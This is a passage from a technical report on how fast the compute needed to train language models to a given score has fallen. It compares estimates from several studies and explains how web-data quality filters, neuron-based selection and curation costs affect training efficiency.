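to their 809 models. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Dividing the period term by the compute coefficient converts it into a compute multiplier, which is how they arrived at the 7.5-fold shared gain. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. For a mathematics benchmark, MATH Level 5, the shared gain over the same time was 11-fold. The developer terms remove lasting differences between companies, though a bias would remain if a company gave more compute to the models it expected to turn out well.

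At the frontier, these gains were small compared with the growth in compute budgets. The top-scoring model in the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the one in the first, and the share of the best score due to scale rose from 77% to 88%.

### Tracing the least compute that reaches a score

A method that needs fewer assumptions tracks the least compute used to reach a given score over time. A researcher picks the score, lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress.

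Mertens and colleagues also applied this approach to their data, using a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for lucky guesses, which a model had already reached by January 2023. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach that score fell from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, a factor of 50. When they included small developers, the factor was close to 8,000. Over the 26 months to March 2025, when the data end, these reductions average about 6-fold and 63-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold from the equation.

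One dataset can produce such different estimates because the equation measures average progress, while the line follows the model that needed the least compute at each date. Even after allowing for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. If that spread followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 50 models would look about five times as efficient as the best of five, even if methods had not improved. The line therefore falls faster partly because developers have released more models. Some of the extra fall is real, since a single model that succeeds with little compute shows that a method for doing so exists. The rest may reflect models that suit one test unusually well, or errors in the compute figures.

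Aaron Scher applied this method to newer models in December 2025, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher used only the training compute figures that Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely" in its database, and measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scher then drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index.

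| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× |
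| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |

Three higher levels, at 50, 55 and 60 points, had only two models each on the line, with rates between 2-fold and 11-fold. The median of all twelve slopes is 16-fold a year. For the other headline figure, Scher gave each level a subjective weight, zero for the three highest, and averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale. The result is 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the post, or a halving time of two months.

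The higher figure depends heavily on the 45-point level, without which the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. That level covers less than seven months, so its yearly rate is an extrapolation. The lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points all start with GPT-4, which scores 21.5, because earlier and weaker models lacked either a score or a compute figure. A model trained with less compute had probably reached 5 points before GPT-4, in which case the line for that level starts too high and falls too steeply.

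Scher tested how much the result depended on individual models by removing them one at a time. At the 10-point level, where only three models define the line, the rate ranged from 1.15-fold to about ten-million-fold a year. At most levels, the rate changed much less. Other choices about which compute figures to trust mostly gave overall rates between 10-fold and 100-fold. Errors in those figures matter more here than in an equation fitted to every model, because the method uses the models with the lowest compute and so tends to select those with underestimated figures. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold, largely because of two such errors in the database.

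As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. A reduction of that size should take 7.1 months at 60-fold a year and 10.4 months at 16-fold. The pair fits the faster rate, but it is not independent evidence, because Scher chose it partly because both models were already close to the best for their compute. The newer model also produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that running the index on it cost around ten times as much.

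Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replied to the post at length. He first argued that the result was mainly due to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Because inefficient models are easy to catch up with, he wanted separate figures for catching up with them and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted rate fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew his claim that the two models were the main cause.

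Shah also objected to the scores, because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind and because test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both points as limitations. Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, lower than the headline figure, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

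### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher also turned this estimate into a forecast. DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the lowest training compute of any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah's forecast was 3 × 10²³, a fall of nearly 13-fold, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The two forecasts were surprisingly close, given how much Scher and Shah disagreed about method. At the chip speed and the November 2026 price used in the first section, the original training run would cost about $7.8 million, compared with about $610,000 for a run using the compute Shah forecast and about $390,000 for one using Scher's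 figure.

Nobody can score the forecasts as written, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index. Early in 2026 it replaced several tests that had become too easy, and in June it upgraded three more and gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. The same DeepSeek model then received much lower scores. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* lists it at 32.9, and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, apparently using a later version, lists it at 25.4. In August the highest score that Artificial Analysis reported for any model was 63, so no model at any price had reached 65 on the version then in use. Sebastian Raschka, who tracks the index in a gallery of model designs, warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Artificial Analysis had released another version, 5.0, by November.

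A fairer test is to find the model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index with the least compute. Several models had passed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp before the deadline. Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 a score of 50 in July, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B in August. Both scores are about twice the older model's 25.4. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all of its 27 billion parameters on every token, it could have trained on only about 1.9 trillion tokens within Shah's figure. The much older Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion, and training the newer model on that many would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Qwen 3.8 27B therefore probably doesn't meet either central forecast, although a weaker model that only just matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp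 might.

The forecasts can't be resolved until someone pairs comparable scores with reliable compute figures. Epoch AI's index would suit this better because it is designed to keep old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144, which ranked 10th of 142 models at its release and later 100th of 242. Many models have overtaken it, but the ranking doesn't show how much compute they needed.

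### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows the main estimates as yearly falls in compute requirements. The figures for Mertens and colleagues are approximate conversions of their totals.

| Study | Method | Yearly fall | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation, text loss | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation, combined benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
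| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Alternative regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Least compute | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Equation, time horizon | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Equation, shared progress | 3.5× | none given |
| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute, major developers | 6× | none given |
| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute, all developers | 63× | none given |
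| Scher | Least compute, median and weighted mean | 16× and 57× | 2× to 200× (overall view) |

The least-compute method generally gives higher figures than the equations, as expected if it follows the best models while the equations follow the average. Differences in skill between laboratories add an error of unknown direction to the equations' estimates. The remaining disagreement comes largely from what each study counts as compute and as capability.

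Many leading developers don't disclose their training compute, so researchers must either leave those models out or rely on outside estimates. Leaving them out can raise or lower the estimated rate at which compute requirements fall. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made Scher's steepest line less steep. Shah expected missing models to lower estimates of the rate more often than they raise them.

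Estimates also differ in how they treat distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis in 2025 because the compute of the final training run leaves out the compute used for the stronger model that supplied the data. Scher included them, arguing that followers will in practice use whatever stronger models already exist. Including them suits questions about access, as long as followers can obtain a stronger model, while excluding them suits questions about the frontier. The distinction is hard to apply because developers often don't reveal whether they distilled a model. The 2025 results changed little when Ho and colleagues added the distilled models back.

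The scores include the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures mostly cover pretraining alone. Scher thought that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the great majority of models in the sample, but named Grok 4 as an exception. When developers use a lot of compute for post-training, part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute that wasn't counted. Ho's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. The improvement comes partly from using more compute for each answer, which training figures also leave out.

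Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that people who quote similar rates often mean different things. Byrnes separates improvements to the learning algorithm, techniques that let models handle longer texts, engineering that gets more work out of a given chip, better data, and changes such as reasoning or image input, which add abilities but don't fit neatly into a measure of efficiency. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) and the corrected balance of parameters and data. Byrnes has no experience training language models and offers these figures as rough impressions.

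Gains from chip engineering are easy to count twice. Suppose a company's training runs at 60% of its chips' peak speed. The company buys more chips, which have trouble exchanging data fast enough, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made the system 1.5 times faster, but anyone who counts that as algorithmic progress and also counts the new chips at 60% of their peak has counted the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this double counting explains part of a widely quoted guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

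Byrnes tested this account on nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, against about $43,000 for the original. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6-fold, chip engineering for 2.5-fold, learning algorithms for 5-fold and better data for 8-fold. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is well below most of the estimates in the table. The split is guesswork, and GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards, but the example shows that training cost can fall much faster than training compute.

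### Best guesses in 2026

In a review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates from this evidence that compute requirements fall about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and the guess liable to change from day to day. The case for a rate of at least several-fold rests on different methods all indicating fast progress, and on direct comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute, which suggests 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because they often share the same compute figures and benchmarks. Ho also points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Over that time, a 10-fold annual fall would make the newer methods about a million times as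 efficient, which is hard to explain by changes in design alone.

Work from the second half of 2026 has not narrowed the range much. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, still quoted estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The newest pooled figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. This is lower than Ho's guess but measures something different. Tadepalli was studying how quickly AI systems could speed up AI research, and the estimate most relevant to that question concerns the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score, while the other three concern training. Tadepalli found that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and that this rate was the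 largest source of uncertainty in the results.

When an actor can afford a given capability depends on both the compute it requires and the price of that compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Combined with Ho's best guess, that rate implies that the cost of reaching a fixed capability would fall about 15-fold a year, and an actor with $1 million could afford what first cost $1 billion after 2.6 years. The wait would be 6.3 years at one end of Ho's interval and 1.6 years at the other. These figures assume that better chip performance per dollar lowers the price buyers pay for compute, but rental prices rose during 2026. They also assume that the actor can use methods as good as those behind the measured rate.

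## Experiments that change only the training data

The estimates in the previous section used statistics to separate the effects of data, algorithms and compute. A controlled experiment isolates the effect of data directly. Researchers keep the model's design and training settings the same, train one copy on each of several datasets, and give every copy the same tests. Differences in score beyond random variation come from the data.

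In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this design to test a curation system of the same name. They prepared six versions of a sample of web text, one raw and five curated in different ways, and trained models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each. After training on 20 billion tokens, the smallest model averaged 37.63% on 11 benchmarks with raw text and 39.99% with text curated by DataOrchestra.

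Converting those 2.36 points into a compute multiplier requires knowing how much compute a developer would need to reach 39.99% with raw text. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.87% on raw text with three times the compute, so the multiplier is roughly 3. The comparison is imperfect because the two models saw different numbers of tokens per parameter. Other experiments train models with several amounts of compute and plot score against compute for each dataset.

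As the first section noted, loss is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on the test text. To see how, suppose that a model has learned the distribution of its training data D perfectly. Its average loss on a test text T is then

loss = H(T) + KL(T ‖ D)

H(T), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the test text is in itself. KL(T ‖ D), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the training distribution fits the test text, and it is zero when the two match. If researchers test each model on held-out text from its own dataset, the second term disappears and the loss measures only how predictable that dataset is, so a corpus of nothing but cookie notices would have the lowest loss. If they test every model on the same text, the first term is equal for all of them, and the dataset that most resembles the test text gives the lowest loss. Benchmark scores also favour datasets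 that resemble the test, but they come closer to measuring what people want a model to do.

### How a quality filter works

The most widely used quality filters rely on a small classifier to compare web pages with a set of reference documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of filter using models with 350 million parameters.

The curator first chooses the reference documents as examples of good text. The developers of the first Llama model used Wikipedia. DCLM used ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers. Reference sets are usually far too small to train a large model on. Nait Saada and colleagues used 325,000 documents from ELI5 and 240,000 from OpenHermes to filter RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens.

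An embedding program then turns each document into a list of numbers, 384 of them in this case, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. The curator takes equal numbers of reference documents and ordinary web pages and fits a logistic regression, which gives any document x a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b so that reference documents score high and ordinary pages score low. A penalty on large weights makes the classifier less likely to memorise its examples, and the curator sets its strength by checking accuracy on documents not used in the fitting.

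Next, the curator scores the crawl and sets a cut-off. To set it, the curator decides what fraction k of the documents to keep, scores a sample to see how the scores are distributed, and finds the score that only the top fraction k exceed. The cut-off can look surprisingly low. According to *FLUX*, the DCLM pipeline keeps any document that its classifier scores above 0.018. A low cut-off doesn't mean that the curator has accepted bad text, because the score ranks documents against one another.

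A stricter cut-off leaves less text to train on. Keeping 10% of a 32-trillion-token crawl leaves about 3.2 trillion tokens, and keeping 1% leaves 320 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model from the first section, which trains on a trillion tokens, would have to go through the smaller set about three times. Nait Saada and colleagues always kept enough text to avoid repetition, so their results isolate the effect of selection and don't measure the harm from running short of text.

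Finally, the curator trains models on the surviving text and tests them. Nait Saada and colleagues mostly used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which even small models do better than chance. They tried five reference sets, and ARC-Easy itself worked best. With four of the sets, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy rose at first but fell at the strictest setting, probably because the filter was selecting documents that were too specialised.

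### Why filtering raises scores

Nait Saada and colleagues measured how well models trained on filtered web pages predicted the filter's reference documents. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss on those documents fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl did, yet scored higher than that model on the ARC-Easy benchmark. This is hard to explain if the filter works by finding pages similar to the reference documents, because training on such pages should improve prediction of those documents.

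The classifier's score explains the contradiction. An ideal classifier gives a document the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how likely the document is among the reference documents and p_web(x) is how likely it is in the crawl. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. Take a document with p_ref = 4 and p_web = 4, in arbitrary units, and another with p_ref = 2 and p_web = 0.2. The first document is more typical of the reference set, but it scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.91. The filter prefers text that is uncommon on the web, and since much of the web is noise, it removes a lot of noise.

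Nait Saada and colleagues also used this ratio to sort one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups. As the filter became stricter, the models predicted the top-scoring group better and the bottom group much worse. The bottom group consists of reference documents that look like ordinary web pages, and some of them are probably poor. Further training on the top group alone improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy results more than further training on the full set did. This helps explain why, as the team also found, filtered web text can be better training material than the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. A curator may therefore gain more from improving the filter than from collecting more reference documents.

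They also tested whether the classifier measures general quality. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text might do better than one trained on the dirty text, even when both are tested on dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This happened with artificial mixtures of clean and corrupted documents but not with the groups that the filter selected, and the team concluded that the classifier captures something closer to style or subject matter. A saving measured with such a filter may therefore apply only to the kind of question used to measure it.

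### Savings depend on the baseline

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) and FineWeb-Edu, both from 2024, established this approach for open datasets, and most later work uses one or the other as a baseline. DCLM extracts text from web pages, applies simple rules, removes duplicates and then applies the classifier described above. It kept 3.8 trillion tokens from 89 crawls. FineWeb-Edu used a language model to grade documents for educational value, then built a classifier from the grades. Filters like these often keep less than a tenth of the text.

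*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) includes a controlled test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The researchers started with 150 billion tokens of web text that had already been through rule-based filtering, selected 30 billion tokens in different ways, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the selections. Random selection gave an average score of 44.9% on six benchmarks, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave 47.4%. The classifier raised the score on hard school science questions by 5.8 points and the score on MMLU by 2.6. It lowered the score on a test of story endings by 1.2 points, evidently because a filter for educational text discards some of what a model needs to follow a story.

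The FLUX pipeline improves on DCLM at several stages. Besides the 34.4% saving at 3 billion parameters mentioned in the first section, it kept 25% more text, with 50 billion tokens from a single crawl where DCLM kept 40 billion. Much of the extra text comes from deleting bad lines and keeping the rest of the page, whereas DCLM usually rejects the whole document. For 530-million-parameter models, *FLUX* reports an average score of 41.23 after text extraction, 42.43 after rule-based filtering, 45.45 after removing duplicates and 48.22 after the final classifiers. Removing duplicates raised the score about as much as the classifiers did.

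The saving of a third corresponds to a small difference in scores. After equal training, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.92% with FLUX data and 50.48% with DCLM data. If the FLUX model gained those 1.44 points over the last third of its training, it was improving by about 2.4 points with each doubling of compute. An error of half a point in either score would move the multiplier from 1.5 to about 1.3 or 1.8, depending on its direction. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the two models scored almost the same, at 32.14% and 31.98%.

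In neuron-based selection, the curator collects examples of the task that the model should learn (360 to 10,000 in these experiments) and runs each one through an existing language model. For each example, a program records the 20 or so neurons that contribute most in each layer, about 0.3% of the total. (A neuron here is one column of a weight matrix W, and its contribution is the absolute value of its dot product with the layer's input, |h·W_k|.) The program does the same for every candidate document and ranks the documents by how many of these neurons they share with the examples. The curator trains on the top 20%.

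The researchers checked that these neurons matter by switching off 20 per layer in the existing model. Its average score fell from 60.6% to 37.1%, while switching off the same number at random lowered it by 0.2 points. In the training experiments, neuron-based selection averaged 49.8% on the six benchmarks. The researchers calculated compute multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42, depending on which other selection method was the baseline. The largest multiplier for a single benchmark was 3.7, on the test of story endings, with random selection as the baseline.

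The 49.8% is an average over six models, each trained on documents selected for one benchmark. A single model trained on documents selected for all six benchmarks at once averaged 48.5%, which cut the lead over the FineWeb-Edu classifier from 2.4 points to 1.1. Part of the gain comes from specialisation, so a general-purpose model can't achieve the full gain.

Companies that sell data curation claim larger savings for their own products. On its website, Datology AI advertises a tenfold reduction in the training compute needed to match or beat leading models. The figure comes from its multilingual work, in which it reports that models of 3 and 8 billion parameters matched public models with 4 to 10 times less compute. Other developers built those public models with their own designs and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Datology AI also reports an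 earlier experiment that came closer to isolating it. The company curated RedPajama v1, a public imitation of the original Llama training data, and trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on the result. They matched the average score of models trained on the uncurated version across 15 tests with 86.9% less compute, a multiplier of 7.7.

| Curation method | Baseline | Largest model compared | Compute multiplier |
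|---|---|---|---|
| *FLUX* | DCLM | 3 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| Neuron-based selection | Random choice and two existing selection methods | 1.2 billion | 1.27 to 2.42 |
| Huang and colleagues | Raw RedPajama-V2 | 1.5 billion | about 3 (rough) |
| Datology AI, earlier experiment | RedPajama v1 | 2.7 billion | 7.7 |
| Datology AI, multilingual | Other developers' models | 8 billion | 4 to 10 |

The larger multipliers mostly come from weaker baselines, or from comparisons that change more than the data. A newcomer who would otherwise train on a raw crawl could gain severalfold from good curation. A newcomer who already uses a well-filtered public corpus has most of that gain and can expect perhaps another 1.5-fold from the newest methods. Multiplying the rows together would overstate the total gain, because all of these methods remove much of the same noise.

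Some recent methods are designed to keep more of the crawled text as well as improve its quality. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the text extractor and the filter with a language model, which follows a written description of useful training text and either converts each web page or discards it. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM from the same pages. Models of up to 2.9 billion parameters trained on these tokens had up to 12.9% lower loss, measured in bits per byte on two evaluation suites, than models trained on data from two existing pipelines. That reduction in loss can't be read as a compute multiplier. The larger yield matters most to developers of large models, who would otherwise run out of filtered text.

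### Filters built around the tests

Several of these methods use the same benchmarks to choose the data and to judge the result. *FLUX* discloses that one of its two final classifiers is trained on web documents that closely resemble the training questions of nine benchmarks, and that the evaluation uses the same nine benchmarks. Neuron-based selection takes its examples from the six benchmarks on which it is tested.

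Benchmarks usually come with separate training and test questions, and curators take care to keep the test questions out, so this isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* describes a check for any run of 13 words or fragments that the examples share with the tests. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a similar check in the open Marin project, which removed 13.66 billion tokens from a collection of over 25 trillion. But such checks only catch copied text. A filter can still fill the training data with passages that resemble the tests in style and subject, and the model will then improve faster on the tests than on other things.

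The mixing stage can introduce the same bias. Held's team sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality and trained about a thousand small models on different mixtures. The team then fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from each group's share, and used the regression to choose the final mixture. This procedure is systematic and uses real training results, but it optimises for whatever the benchmarks measure.

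This bias matters for access in two ways. First, the published multipliers probably overstate how much curation helps with abilities outside the tests, which cover school science, common sense, stories and general knowledge. None of the tests resembles the long technical tasks that matter most for misuse. Second, someone who wants a model for one narrow purpose doesn't care about average ability. The single-benchmark results for neuron-based selection suggest that this person could save more compute than the developer of a general model, if the crawl contains enough relevant text and a good set of examples exists.

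### How much of algorithmic progress is data progress

The experiments so far compare datasets at one point in time, so they don't measure how much of the yearly fall in compute requirements comes from data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspected that most of it does. One reason to think so is that algorithmic progress, in practice, covers every improvement that compute doesn't explain, including better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have nearly the same design and training method as Meta's much older Llama 2, but they perform far better. Their training data is larger and much closer to the tasks on which people judge models, with large amounts of generated mathematics, code and questions. Developers have also paid heavily for expert-written material. By mid-2025, two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

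Comparisons like the one between Qwen3 and Llama 2 are suggestive, but a larger dataset also means more training compute, and nobody outside the companies can train Llama 2's design on Qwen3's data. People who hold this view concede that part of the improvement resembles coaching for an exam. As a cleaner test, they proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

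An experiment published in September 2026 used public material to test the effect of changing only the training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published training recipe (the network design, optimiser and associated settings), from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokeniser throughout, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each combination and budget, they also searched for the best balance of parameters and tokens. They used loss to choose this balance, which is valid because the models being compared were trained on the same dataset.

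At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and changing the recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. Per year, that is 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes. The proportions are similar to those in Steven Byrnes's guess in the previous section, which attributed 8-fold of the nanochat project's progress to data and 5-fold to learning algorithms.

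Multiplying the two yearly rates gives 1.87, but the measured combined rate was only 1.57. Over six years, the product implies a 44-fold gain, whereas replacing both the 2019 recipe and dataset with their 2025 versions gave about 15-fold. The separate gains would multiply exactly if the new recipe saved the same factor of compute at every scale and with every dataset. But with the 2025 data alone, a model reaches the old score after about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The new recipe would have to cut that by another 3.7-fold, and its advantage may be smaller in such small runs. The new recipe and data may also solve some of the same problems, since noisy text can destabilise training and several of the newer design features exist to keep it stable. The combined gain from the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested also fell short of the product of the separate gains.

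The experimenters also found that, across all 49 combinations at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. This suggests that few data improvements depend on a particular recipe. The result is compatible with the shortfall because it describes scores at a fixed budget, while a multiplier describes the budget needed to reach a fixed score. The 88% is approximate because they trained only one model for each combination.

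The result supports the claim that data mattered more than recipes, but only at a very small scale. At the chip speed and rental price used in the first section, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about seven hours on one H100 and costs about $20. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took roughly 380,000 times as much compute. Many changes to model design are meant to make very large runs possible, by preventing numerical failures or keeping thousands of chips busy, and a run this small benefits little from them. Large models may also depend less on careful data selection, because they have room to learn from messy text. Both effects would reduce the share of the improvement due to data at the frontier.

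The experiment may also understate data progress. The datasets were mostly different selections from the same web crawls, so the comparison leaves out text from new sources, expert-written answers and most synthetic data. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a deliberately varied dataset with scientific papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so training on patents does little to raise a model's score. The Pile might well do better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

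The combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below the 2.7-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated from released models in 2024. The experiment was small, with limited tuning of the settings and only one recipe and one dataset to represent each year. The result is best treated as a lower estimate of what public recipes and web curation contributed, and as evidence that a small developer gains more from adopting the newest public dataset than the newest public design.

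### What curation costs

Every saving above counts only the compute used for training. Running a model over a corpus also takes compute, which Huang and colleagues estimate with the formula

C = 2N(D_in + D_out)

where N is the number of parameters in the curating model, D_in the number of tokens it reads and D_out the number it writes. The factor is 2 where training has 6, because the model only produces predictions and nobody adjusts its parameters. If a 1-billion-parameter model rewrites a trillion tokens at equal length, it uses 2 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The first section's training run, with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the rewriting adds a little under 10%.

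The ratio of curation compute to training compute depends mainly on the relative sizes of the two models. If the curating model has N_c parameters, the trained model has N, and the trained model reads each rewritten token once, rewriting takes 4N_c / 6N as much compute as training. A rewriter as large as the trained model therefore adds two-thirds to the training compute. A filter writes almost nothing, but it has to read the tokens it discards as well as those it keeps. If it keeps a fraction k of the tokens, it uses N_c / (3kN) as much compute as training. A 110-million-parameter classifier that keeps 10% of a crawl for a 7-billion-parameter model adds about 5%.

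In experiments with small models, curation can take more compute than training. Huang and colleagues put the compute for their system at 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a web sample of 40 billion tokens. Training their 0.5-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thirteenth as much. Training their 7-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the curation. For neuron-based selection, analysing the 150 billion candidate tokens took 192 hours on an H100, while training the 1.2-billion-parameter model takes roughly 150 hours at the speed assumed in the first section.

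Sharing the work changes the calculation. Suppose that curation has a multiplier of m for training alone and costs c times as much as one training run on the curated data, and that r runs of the same size share the result. The multiplier after counting everything is

m / (1 + c/r)

For the 7-billion-parameter example, with m = 3 and a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, c is about 0.095 and the net multiplier is 2.7 even for a single run. For Huang and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter model, m is about 3 and c is about 13, so a single run would use nearly five times as much total compute as training on raw text to the same score. If 100 such runs shared the curated data, the net multiplier would be about 2.7.

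The steps that use the least compute often provide much of the benefit. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, discarding worthless passages alone raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 37.63% to 38.88%, over half of the full system's gain for a fifteenth of its compute. *FLUX* compares two kinds of classifier on 100 billion tokens. The simpler one, which looks only at words and short phrases, finished in 30 minutes, while a 110-million-parameter network took 21.5 hours.

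Curators can also use a large model once and then train a small one to imitate it. Liang trained three small programs in sequence, the largest with 68 million parameters, to reproduce a large language model's decisions about which pages to keep, and they agreed with it 94.6% of the time. The two programs that are neural networks use at most about a twentieth as much compute for each token they read as a 1-billion-parameter rewriter. The best models trained on the pages the programs selected beat those trained on the large model's own selection by 5.3–9.1% in bits per byte.

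These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the small runs used to tune a mixture. A group starting from nothing would have to pay for all of these, but few groups need to start from nothing. Held reports that the Marin project has published its processing code and the results of its small training runs. Liang used the three small programs to build a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models needed to reproduce it. The dataset contains 17 times as much text as the 7-billion-parameter example needs. A developer who starts from such a published corpus pays only for storage and training.

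## Experiments on whether efficiency gains hold at larger scale

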